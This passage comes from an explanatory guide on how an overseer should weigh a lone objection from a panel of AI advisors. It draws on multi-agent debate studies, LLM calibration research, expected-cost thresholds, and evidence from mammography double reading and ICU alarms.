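GPT-4o found more of the correct minorities than the classifier did, but it also overturned many correct majorities. Its reversals were right 43% of the time, compared with 25.5% for always siding with the minority. It still lowered accuracy, because each wrong reversal cancels out a right one and fewer than half were right. The overseer of the payment system can instead respond to the objection by running a test. A needless test does much less harm than a double charge, so a judge that is right 43% of the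 time could be very useful for deciding when to run one.

The classifier is a set of decision trees that uses 22 features of the debate to estimate the probability that the minority is right. Ten describe how the models behaved, four describe the pattern of votes, and eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning. The three features it used most were how often other models endorsed the minority's reasoning, how often they endorsed the majority's, and the difference between the two. The fourth was the number of models that had switched sides without giving a substantive reason, and the fifth was the gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two sides' reasoning.

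The ranking shows how often the trees used each feature, which is only a rough guide to how much it helped. Removing a group of features is a better test. Without the ten behavioural features, the classifier made 35 right reversals and 15 wrong ones, instead of 39 and 9. He and colleagues suggest that a majority is less reliable when the minority's reasoning gets almost as much endorsement as the majority's. In the payment example, an advisor's approval would partly support the objection if the advisor conceded that the bank could take the money and reply late, even if it called this unlikely.

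He and colleagues blame three of the nine wrong reversals on ambiguous questions. In the other six, the minority was wrong but behaved like a correct one, holding its position and offering what looked like independent arguments. GPT-4o-mini was the minority in six of the nine. It had instructions to be sceptical of groupthink and to change its answer only if it found a real error in its own reasoning, which may partly explain its firmness.

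The 81% success rate comes from only 48 reversals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 90%. The 81% may also be too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for overturning the majority on each question set, using the same predictions they then scored. With a single threshold for all six sets, the best possible gain fell from 1.7 to 1.1 percentage points. All 20 reruns with different random seeds showed a gain, but they used the same questions. The models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so neither the 25.5% nor the classifier's thresholds should be applied directly to a current panel.

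### AgentAuditor

Minority Sentinel relies mostly on how the models behave in a debate. AgentAuditor compares their arguments at the point where they diverge. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe how it works:

1. The software splits each model's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with nearly the same meaning into a tree, which forks wherever the models' reasoning diverges.
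3. At each fork, another language model, the auditor, sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the better facts, logic and assumptions.
4. The auditor follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer.

In one example, the models had to work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends, who would each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza had 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza had eight, so the right answer is three of each. One model added the two kinds of slices together, so it couldn't convert the total into pizzas correctly. Another counted a seventh person. The auditor could find these errors by comparing a few steps instead of rereading three full solutions.

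The payment advisors probably all agree that the new code retries a payment after a timeout. They may first disagree about whether a timeout means the bank hasn't taken the money. If so, the overseer should check that step, and the rest of their reasoning matters much less.

Yang and colleagues tested cases where the majority was wrong but a minority had the right answer, as well as cases where the majority was right. This table shows how often each method chose the right answer on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AMC):

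| Method | GSM8K, majority wrong | GSM8K, majority right | AMC, majority wrong | AMC, majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A model reads every solution and picks one | 7% | 90% | 73% | 83% |
| AgentAuditor | 65% | 97% | 82% | 92% |

On school mathematics, AgentAuditor chose the minority's answer in most of the cases where it was correct, and rarely overturned a correct majority. When the majority was wrong, having a model solve the problem again from scratch gave the right answer only 35% of the time. The AMC figures are less reliable because they seem to be based on only about a dozen problems.

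An auditor can also be swayed by how many models support each branch. To counter this, the researchers built training examples from questions with known answers, where at least one model was right and another was wrong. They found the fork where the two split and trained the auditor to prefer the branch leading to the right answer. The majority was correct in some examples and the minority in others, so the auditor couldn't succeed by counting supporters. The researchers also varied the order of the branches.

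The training method is direct preference optimisation, which compares the auditor with a fixed copy of the model from before training. For each pair of branches, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(p_right / q_right) − log(p_wrong / q_wrong)])

Here p is the probability that the auditor picks a branch, q is the same probability for the fixed copy, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the auditor close to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the auditor becomes more likely, relative to the copy, to pick the right branch and less likely to pick the wrong one. The auditor still sees how many models support each branch. An overseer who uses an ordinary model to compare arguments can leave those counts out.

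AgentAuditor was less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When it overruled the majority, its answer was right 26% of the time on one set of questions and 39% on another. Accuracy still rose by about four percentage points on each set, because its wrong answers often replaced majority answers that were also wrong. In most cases where the majority was wrong, none of the three models had the right answer, so no method of choosing between them could have helped.

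The models in these tests had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller with stronger models. On school mathematics, the gain over a majority vote was 3 to 4 percentage points with the weakest model and less than 1 with the strongest. The strongest model also answered 91% of the GSM8K questions correctly by itself, while the majority in Minority Sentinel answered only 71% correctly on its sample from the same benchmark. Minority Sentinel's sample may have been unusually hard, or its scoring unusually strict, which is another reason not to rely on its 25.5% figure.

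### Why another language model may make the same mistake

He and colleagues think GPT-4o judged the debates badly because it shared the debaters' blind spots. They didn't test this directly, but it is plausible. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, as in the legal test by Manrique and colleagues. Sánchez compared six models on questions about financial documents and found that they tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation was 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional regrading.

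In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models a random string of characters and asked them to pick A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed much more often than chance would produce. Shared knowledge can't explain that, so the models must also share tendencies in how they choose.

Yang and colleagues' auditor often found the correct minority even though it usually came from the same model family as the models it was judging, so an arbiter doesn't necessarily share the errors of related models. But the auditor had been trained on similar questions with known answers, which an overseer's arbiter usually won't have been. Before trusting an arbiter, the overseer should test it on old cases where the majority turned out to be wrong.

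Running the code is a different kind of check because it doesn't depend on whether the code looks right. Shu ran a fifth of the available tests on each piece of code and replaced one of the seven models' votes with the result. In 2,037 replacements before the debate, the panel's verdict changed eight times, and every change corrected an error. After the debate, the replacement changed no verdicts. The effect was small because a single vote can change the verdict only when the panel is split four to three. An overseer who has a decisive test for the double charge should let it settle that question and not count it as one more vote.

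### What stated confidence is worth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether a panel is more accurate when it gives more weight to confident answers. They used five open-weight models and four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions. Neither choosing the most confident answer nor weighting votes by confidence consistently improved accuracy. For example, weighting a model's repeated answers by confidence raised accuracy from 80% to 84% for one model on factual questions but lowered it from 25% to 17% for another on expert-level ones. Each set had only 35 to 100 questions, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

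The models' confidence also correlated with how much agreement they predicted, almost as strongly as it did with accuracy. If the payment advisors behave the same way, a lone objector that predicts disagreement may understate its confidence, and the four approving advisors may overstate theirs.

Newer models differ widely in how well calibrated they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. It used the Brier score, where lower is better and someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, and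 the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone.

Sánchez tested more recent models on questions about financial documents. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it was at least 90% confident in all 123 answers and its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated at high confidence. On answers where it was at least 90% confident, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. When the models had to find the evidence among irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers from all six models had at least 80% confidence. That figure fell to about 50% in the provisional regrading, because the original grader had marked some correct answers as wrong.

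Calibration also depends on the type of question and on when the model gives its confidence. *Beyond Calibration (2026)* found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much larger for logic problems than for trivia. Claude's gap on logic problems grew from 0.34 before solving them to 0.47 afterwards, and its confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. Long reasoning can apparently make a model more certain without making it more accurate.

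The wording of the request also affects how much confidence a model reports. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely agreed. On the numerical scale, 87% of responses were 90 or higher. When the models could pass, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero, so answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above two in three. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90% confidence.

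Stated confidence can still help to compare one advisor's answers with one another. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd (2026)*, models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. They did so between 23% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and the models, but wider ranges went with larger errors. An advisor's "90%" may therefore not correspond to a 90% chance of being right, but it may still be a stronger warning than the same advisor's "60%".

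### Testing one advisor's calibration

Developers can train models to be better calibrated, but an overseer can also learn how to read an advisor's numbers from its record. Suppose the company has followed up 40 of the fifth advisor's flags:

| Stated probability of a fault | Flags | Turned out right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 60% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 25% |

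The advisor stated 75% on average but was right 25% of the time, so it is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.415, much worse than the 0.1875 it would have got by saying 25% every time. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

- Uncertainty depends only on how often the flags are right overall: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.
- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that were right. Both groups are off by 50 percentage points, so it is 0.5² = 0.25.
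- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate. Both groups differ from 25% by 15 percentage points, so it is 0.15² = 0.0225.

The advisor is badly calibrated, but its confidence is still informative. If the overseer reads "90%" as 40% and "60%" as 10%, the calibration error disappears and the score falls to 0.165, which is better than the score for saying 25% every time. These corrected figures apply to the advisor's flags in general, so the overseer still has to account for the four approvals.

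Forty flags give only a rough estimate. With eight right out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Collecting 40 flags would also take around 600 reviewed changes, since the advisor flags about 6.5% of them. The company should use the same wording every time and start a new record when the developer replaces the model. It should also record the probabilities the advisor gives when it approves a change, because flags alone can't show how confident it was about the faults it missed.

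### Questions for the objector and the majority

The overseer should ask these questions after saving the first answers, without telling any advisor how many others agree with it.

For the objector:

- Which step fails, and what exact sequence of events would make a customer pay twice?
- What test would show that the objection is wrong?
- Which document, log or test result does the objection depend on, and where can someone check it?
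- What is the probability of a fault, and what base rate does that assume?

For each advisor that approved the change:

- What happens if the bank takes the money but replies after the time limit, and which part of the code prevents a second charge?
- Which is the first step in the objector's argument that is wrong, and what evidence shows this?
- Which parts of the change did it test, and which did it assume would work?
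- What new evidence would make it withdraw its approval?

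## Setting the base rate and the threshold for acting

The payment company can estimate how often a lone objection is right by counting how many of its earlier lone objections were right. It doesn't need to know how independent the four approvals are, because any errors the advisors share have already affected that count. The overseer also needs to know how likely a fault must be before ignoring the objection carries a greater expected loss than acting on it.

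### Counting past objections

The count depends on which past cases the company treats as similar. If it uses every lone objection to any software change, it mixes warnings about double charges with complaints about a misplaced button. If it uses only objections to retry code, it may have only four cases. A reasonable class of cases would be lone objections from the current five advisors to changes in code that moves money. The company should choose the class before anyone reads the present objection, because a person who has already decided can usually find a class that supports their view.

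If the advisors err independently at the rates used so far, about one change in five will draw exactly one objection, so collecting 60 lone objections would take about 300 changes. Collecting 60 lone objections from the fifth advisor would take about 1,500 changes.

Suppose the company has 60 lone objections and 6 of them were right, which is 10%. Six is a small number, so the company adds imaginary cases to the record, as with the fifth advisor's flags on retry code. This time they come from an earlier estimate, or prior. Another team with a similar panel has found that about 5% of lone objections are right. The company decides that this is worth as much as 20 cases of its own, one of them right. The combined estimate is

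(1 + 6) / (20 + 60) = 7/80 ≈ 8.8%

The true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. The weight given to the prior matters most while the record is short. If the company had treated the other team's experience as equivalent to 200 cases, the estimate would have been 6.2%. If it had kept the original prior but had 600 objections of its own, 60 of them right, the estimate would have been 9.8%.

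The 8.8% already takes the four approvals into account, so multiplying by them again would count them twice. The content of the objection can still change the figure. At the rates assumed earlier, the fifth advisor names a specific failing step in 75% of its correct flags and 20% of its false alarms. If those rates also hold for lone objections, a specific objection multiplies the odds by 3.75 and raises the probability from 8.8% to about 26%. A vague one lowers it to about 3%.

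### Objections that nobody followed up

Correct objections are hard to count because companies tend to investigate only the ones they take seriously. Suppose the company investigated 20 of the 60 objections, found 4 real faults, and released the other 40 changes without checking them further. If it leaves those 40 out, it will conclude that 20% of lone objections are right, which is probably too high because it investigated the most convincing ones. If it counts all 40 as false alarms, it gets 6.7%, which is too low if any of them was right. Medical researchers call the error from checking only some results verification bias.

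The company can correct this by auditing a random sample of the dismissed objections. If engineers examine 20 of the 40 and find one fault, the company estimates that there were two faults among all 40, because half were audited. Adding the 4 faults it already knew about gives the 6 in 60 used above.

That estimate is less certain than a full count. With one fault in the 20 audited changes, all 40 could plausibly contain as many as seven, which would make 11 of the 60 objections right. A company that audits only one in ten must count each fault it finds as ten, so its estimate will vary even more.

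The cases to audit have to be chosen at random, since an overseer who picks them will probably pick the worrying ones. The sample should also include some changes that all five advisors approved, without the engineers being told which are which. This keeps the engineers from checking a change less carefully because they know somebody has already dismissed the objection to it, and it helps the company learn about faults that no advisor flagged. Waiting for customers to complain takes less work than an audit, but it misses any fault that hasn't yet caused visible harm.

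### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a pause costs C and prevents a loss of L if the change is faulty. With a probability p of a fault, ignoring the objection has an expected cost of pL, while pausing costs C whether or not there is a fault. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L

The threshold for acting is the cost of a pause divided by the average cost of a fault. If a pause costs $10,000 and a double-charging fault costs $2 million on average, the threshold is 0.5%. Four fully independent approvals left a 0.06% chance of a fault, an expected loss of about $1,300, so the overseer should release the change. Approvals from four copies of one model left a 6.4% chance, an expected loss of $128,000, so the overseer should pause. The decision changes from pausing to releasing when the number of independent approvals rises from two to three, because the chance of a fault drops from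 1.4% to 0.3%.

An overseer who doesn't know how independent the advisors are can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four are effectively copies and a 90% chance that they are independent. The average probability of a fault is then 0.7%, which is enough to justify a pause. A pause is justified whenever the chance that they are copies is above about 7%. Since Kohli's panels of four were worth about two independent votes, the payment overseer would need unusually good evidence of independence to dismiss this objection outright.

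L is often the hardest number to estimate. The overseer can avoid some of this difficulty by calculating how large L must be to justify a pause. At 8.8%, a $10,000 pause is worthwhile if a fault costs more than about $114,000, and the overseer may be confident that it does without knowing whether it costs $1 million or $3 million. L should be the average loss from the faults that the pause would prevent, including harm to customers. Using the worst case would make nearly every objection look worth a pause. C should include the engineers' time and the cost of going without the change.

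### A ladder of responses

A pause is only one possible response. The overseer could also ask the objector for evidence, run a quick test or reject the change. A check that costs K and catches a share s of faults is better than doing nothing when

p > K / (sL)

So if the $10,000 pause caught only half of all faults, its threshold would double to 1%. To choose between two responses, the overseer divides the extra cost of the more expensive one by the extra loss it prevents. The figures below are invented, but the order is probably typical:

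| Response | Cost | Share of faults stopped | Cheapest when the probability of a fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the change | $0 | 0% | Below 0.025% |
| Ask the objector for evidence | $50 | 10% | 0.025% to 0.2% |
| Simulate a slow bank | $2,000 | 60% | 0.2% to 1.1% |
| Pause for a full review | $10,000 | 95% | 1.1% to 63% |
| Reject the change | $200,000 if it was sound | 100% | Above 63% |

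For example, a full review costs $8,000 more than the simulation and stops another 35% of faults. Dividing $8,000 by 35% of $2 million gives a threshold of 1.1%. This is higher than the 0.5% threshold for a pause when the only alternative was to do nothing, because the simulation already catches most faults for much less money.

With four independent approvals, the probability is 0.06%, which is still high enough that the overseer should at least ask a question. With two, it is 1.4%, which calls for a full review according to the table, but asking first may still save money. A specific answer would raise the probability to about 5% and confirm the need for the review. A vague answer would lower it to about 0.5%, where the simulation is enough.

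Rejecting a change outright makes sense only when a fault is very likely, because a review would usually find the fault, and the company could then fix it and keep the change. Rejecting whenever the chance of a fault is 6.4% would discard a sound change about 94% of the time.

A change may still need the full review after a clean test result. If the probability of a fault is 6.4% and the simulation misses 40% of faults, a clean result lowers that probability only to 2.7%, which is still more than enough to justify the review. Running the same simulation again would add little, because it would probably miss the same faults. If the simulation also wrongly reports a fault in 3% of sound changes, and each false report leads to a $10,000 review, its expected cost rises from $2,000 to about $2,300.

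### Actions that can't be undone

If the company can release the change to 1% of customers, watch for double charges and refund them, a fault might cost only $20,000. A $10,000 pause would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a fault were above 50%. The limited release also tests the change, though only weakly if no bank is slow that day.

Some actions can't be reversed, such as deleting the only copy of the old payment records. L is larger for these actions because nobody can limit the damage once they discover it. Waiting is also more valuable because it keeps the choice open while new information arrives. Suppose the chance of a fault is only 0.3%, but the bank will confirm tomorrow exactly how its system behaves. Waiting a day costs $1,000 and avoids an expected loss of $6,000. The overseer should therefore compare the expected loss with the cost of the shortest delay that would bring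 a useful answer, which may be much less than the cost of a full pause.

A pause can also do permanent harm. If the change closes a security hole that thieves are already using, and a pause would let them steal another $500,000, the threshold rises to 25%. An objection to an urgent fix therefore needs much stronger support than an objection to a new feature, even if a fault in either would cost the same.

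### Objections that predict a catastrophe

Dividing by L means that a lone objector could stop every release by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose the fifth advisor says that the change could bring down the whole banking network and cost $20 billion. The threshold for a $10,000 pause then falls to 0.00005%, and almost any objection is more likely than that to be right. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

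The probability p has to be that of the loss in question. The 1.4% is the chance of any fault, and very few faults bring down a banking network. If one fault in 100,000 did, the possibility would add $2,800 to an expected loss of $28,000, which is worth including but doesn't change the decision. The overseer should also set L for each type of change in advance, so that a frightening description can't raise it. If an advisor predicts disaster for every change, sound or faulty, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the overseer's estimate.

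Some organisations run systems whose failure would cost billions, and if they ignored every probability below 0.1%, they would miss some of their most serious risks. But a pause could also have a tiny chance of causing a disaster, and the formula has to count that chance too.

A sensible compromise is to let any objection trigger a cheap check but require evidence for anything more expensive. If the check costs $2,000, an advisor that objects alone to 40 out of 1,000 changes can cost the company at most $80,000, however alarming its claims are. Frequent checks may also make people less attentive to each one. An advisor warning of a real catastrophe should be able to identify the step that fails, so the check can focus on that step.

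### Mammograms read by two radiologists

Breast cancer screening provides a much larger record of lone objections than any software company has. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (breast X-ray). If they disagree, a third reader or a group settles the disagreement through a separate examination, called arbitration, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. When one radiologist suspects cancer and the other does not, the situation is like one AI advisor objecting while another approves, or while four copies of one model approve.

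In Norway, two radiologists each score every mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either one sends it to a consensus meeting. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 screenings, and in 54,447 of them only one radiologist objected. Those objections led to 1,326 cancer diagnoses, or 23.6% of all the cancers the screening found. The programme would have missed these cancers if it had recalled women only when both radiologists were suspicious.

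The consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 cases, but this includes some that both readers had flagged. Hofvind, Geller and Skaane (2008), in *Arbitration Cancers in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening Program*, report that 17,488 lone objections led to a recall, so the meetings must have dismissed the other 36,959. The precision of the objections before and after arbitration was therefore:

| | Cases | Cancers found | Precision |
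|---|---|---|---|
| One reader objected | 54,447 | 1,326 | 2.4% |
| One reader objected, woman recalled | 17,488 | 1,326 | 7.6% |
| Both readers objected | 21,928 | 4,285 | 19.5% |
| Both readers objected, woman recalled | 18,575 | 4,285 | 23.1% |

Arbitration removed about two-thirds of the lone objections and roughly tripled the precision of the rest. A lone objection was informative even before arbitration. Screening found cancer in 0.54% of all cases, so the odds of cancer were about 4.6 times higher than the base rate when one reader was suspicious and the other was not. In the payment example, one flag and one approval multiply the odds of a fault by 3.4.

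The study also reports 117 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next, among the 40,312 dismissed cases. Recalling every dismissed woman would have meant about 345 recalls for each interval cancer, compared with 13 recalls per cancer among the lone objections that the meetings upheld. By the threshold formula, dismissing these cases made sense if finding such a cancer earlier was worth less than about 345 unnecessary recalls. This assumes that recalls would have found all 117 cancers, though some had probably not yet grown or were invisible on the mammogram.

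But the 117 leaves out cancers that turned up at the next screening. Newer Norwegian data include them. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after screenings between 2006 and 2017. One reader objected in 35,818 cases. Of those women, 8,810 were recalled, and 697 of them had cancer. The objection was dismissed for the other 27,008 women, of whom 97 had an interval cancer and 243 had a cancer detected at the next screening.

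The precision of a lone objection in these data depends on how one treats the dismissed cases:

- Leaving them out gives 7.9%.
- Counting them all as false alarms gives 1.9%.
- Counting every later cancer as a correct objection gives 2.9%.

The last figure is too high, because women whom both readers had cleared also developed cancer. Subtracting the cancers expected at those women's rate leaves roughly 200 of the 340 later cancers, which puts the precision at about 2.5%. That may still be slightly too high if the dismissed women were at greater risk to begin with. Looking only at the recalled cases causes by far the largest error, and a company would make the same error if it followed up only the objections it had acted on.

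The follow-up also makes dismissal look riskier. There were about 80 dismissed lone objections for each later cancer, or about 135 for each cancer above the expected number, instead of 345. The interval cancers that followed a dismissal had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes. For cancers that screening found after a lone objection, the figures were 11 mm and 16%. These are different tumours, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the delay, but it gives some idea of the harm a wrong dismissal can do.

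English data show that arbitration can make a second reader worthwhile even for a programme that wants fewer recalls. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration reduced it to 4.08%. The second reader flagged 11,562 women whom the first had not, and 627 of them had cancer, a precision of 5.4% before arbitration. This is more than twice the Norwegian figure. One likely reason is that Norway counts a score of "probably benign" as an objection, so its readers object on weaker suspicions.

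The 627 cancers made up 8.9% of the total. They were smaller than the others and more often confined to the milk ducts. Some cancers of this kind would never have caused harm, so correct lone objections may bring less benefit on average than cancer detections overall.

Programmes also arbitrate in different ways. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Some centres sent cases to arbitration even when both readers wanted a recall, to keep the number of recalls down.

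### When the lone reader is an AI

Several recent studies have added an AI system to the two radiologists, so they show what happens when the AI objects alone. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial, which screened about 55,000 women, a consensus meeting discussed every mammogram that either radiologist or the AI had flagged. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the counts. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested an AI on 10,889 women in Scotland, where senior readers reviewed any decision not to recall that the AI objected to. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used an AI as a third reader for 15,356 women in Germany.

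| Lone objector | Objections | Recalled | Cancers | Precision before arbitration | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, Sweden | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| AI, Sweden | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 1.0% | 22% |
| AI, Scotland | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 0.8% | 20% |
| AI, Germany | 861 | 149 | 10 | 1.2% | 6.7% |

All four precision figures before arbitration are lower than the Norwegian ones, as expected, because each objector here faced two readers, rather than one, who saw nothing wrong. The AI's objections still added a useful number of detected cancers, with 11 on top of 106 in Scotland and 10 on top of 105 in Germany.

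In Sweden, the meetings recalled 14% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet the AI's objections led to the detection of about twice as many cancers. The meetings seem to have set a higher threshold for the AI than for a colleague. The 22% precision after arbitration doesn't prove this, because a stricter filter tends to raise precision whoever is objecting. The number of cancers per original objection is better evidence, but with 9 cancers against 19, the difference could still be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* offers another possible explanation, that the signs the AI picked up were less obvious to a radiologist. It also reports that the researchers still had to count the interval cancers among the dismissed cases.

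The other two studies in the table have the same gap. Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as negative if the consensus meeting recommended no further tests, and de Vries and colleagues did not yet have their three-year follow-up. The AI's precision before arbitration may therefore be higher than the table shows.

An English study had the follow-up that these lacked. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from 45,602 women, replaced the second reader with an AI and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. The researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer over the following 39 months. The arbitrators overruled the AI correctly in 2,307 cases and wrongly in 93, so 3.9% of the overruled flags belonged to women who had cancer or later developed it. At one of the two centres, pairs also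 reviewed cases that the first reader had flagged, so some of the overruled flags were not lone objections.

Of the 93 cancers, 80 were originally found only between screenings or at the next screening. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32% of interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these rates fell to 9% and 6%. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's early warnings along with its false alarms.

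Many of those warnings were only loosely right. The researchers could check the location in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. Similarly, if the fifth payment advisor warns of a double charge and engineers find a rounding error instead, the company should record that the change was faulty but the advisor's argument was wrong. Otherwise its records will make the advisor's arguments look more reliable than they are.

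The base rate can also depend heavily on who is objecting to whom. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system with a "safety net" that warned radiologists about suspicious mammograms. The safety net showed 2,233 warnings, and 204 of them (9.1%) led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the 8,032 cases that went to a consensus meeting even though the AI had tagged the mammogram as normal, only 20 (0.25%) turned out to be cancer. Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the warning, but the gap is so large that a single base rate for all disagreements would be badly wrong for both kinds. A company with enough cases should keep a separate record for each advisor.

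The Scottish study shows how a quick first check makes it practical to hear more objections. The senior readers dealt with 63% of the AI's 1,345 objections in 30 seconds or less each, and still found three of the 11 cancers that way. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, they compared the mammogram with older images, which the AI couldn't use, and saw no notable change. De Vries and colleagues also calculated that with a stricter setting, the AI would have raised 896 objections instead of 1,345, led to 45 recalls instead of 55 and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The more sensitive setting therefore required 449 extra reviews and ten extra recalls to find one more cancer.

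## Keeping objections from being ignored

Suppose the payment company's panel reviews 1,000 changes a day, of which 20 are faulty. Each advisor still flags 80% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. If the five advisors err independently, they all approve a given sound change 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so about 222 of the 980 sound changes draw at least one objection, as do nearly all of the 20 faulty ones. The overseer has about 242 disputed changes to examine, and only about 8% of them are faulty. At ten minutes each, examining them would take about 40 hours a day.

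Adding advisors makes this worse:

| Independent advisors | Sound changes with an objection | Faulty changes with an objection | Share of disputed changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 16.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 140 | 19.8 | 12% |
| 5 | 222 | 20.0 | 8% |
| 10 | 393 | 20.0 | 5% |

Going from three advisors to five catches about one more fault a week and adds 82 false alarms a day.

Around 200 of the 242 disputed changes a day have only one objector. If the advisors are independent, only about one lone objection every eight days is right, so the overseer may want to ignore them. That would leave 42 changes a day, 47% of them faulty. But if four of the five advisors are copies of one model, the fifth objects alone to about 50 changes a day and is right about three of them. Ignoring lone objections would then let through more than 1,000 faults a year that the panel had caught. Real panels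 are usually somewhere between these two cases, so the company needs a way to handle many objections without discarding the lone ones.

### Why larger panels look divided

Sasahara and colleagues examined how often a user will see a panel split. They count a split as "visible dissent" only if each side has at least two votes, so a lone objection doesn't qualify. Even so, if every advisor has the same accuracy below 100% and errs independently, both visible dissent and a correct majority become nearly certain as the panel grows. Sasahara and colleagues show that which of the two approaches certainty faster depends on whether the advisors' accuracy is above or below 80%.

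The 80% comes from comparing two probabilities that shrink as the panel grows. Let each of K advisors be right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. In a large panel, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly in proportion to (2√(pq))ᴷ, and the chance of a unanimous or nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly in proportion to pᴷ. The two rates are equal when

p = 2√(pq), which means p = 4q, or p = 0.8

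When advisors are less than 80% accurate, adding more of them makes near-unanimity decline faster than wrong majorities, so a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 6 advisors at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%, and it never happens at 80% or above.

The crossing point doesn't tell the overseer when to stop adding advisors, because a split panel can still have a correct majority. It is also hard to apply to a benchmark score, which is an average. Fourteen advisors who are right 70% of the time on every question are split more often than their majority is right. If they are instead right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the rest, they still average 70%, but their majority is right more often than they are split.

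The chance of any disagreement, including a lone objection, is 1 − pᴷ − qᴷ. Five advisors with 80% accuracy would disagree on 67% of questions. The payment panel disagrees on only 23% of sound changes because each advisor is right about 95% of them.

In the simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated errors made splits less common. If a panel disagrees less often than independent advisors would, even after the company has allowed for easy questions and differences in accuracy, its advisors may be making the same mistakes. With four copies and a fifth advisor, the payment panel would dispute 115 changes a day instead of 242, but it would miss a fault on most days. A company that picks the panel with the fewest disputes to save the overseer's time could easily choose this one.

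### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have a similar problem with the monitors that track patients' vital signs. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most of the 2.56 million alarms appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

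Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the rate could be quite different in another month. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a deadly rhythm, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

Many of the correct alarms weren't useful either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. But all 12 were life-threatening, so the staff couldn't safely ignore that type of alarm.

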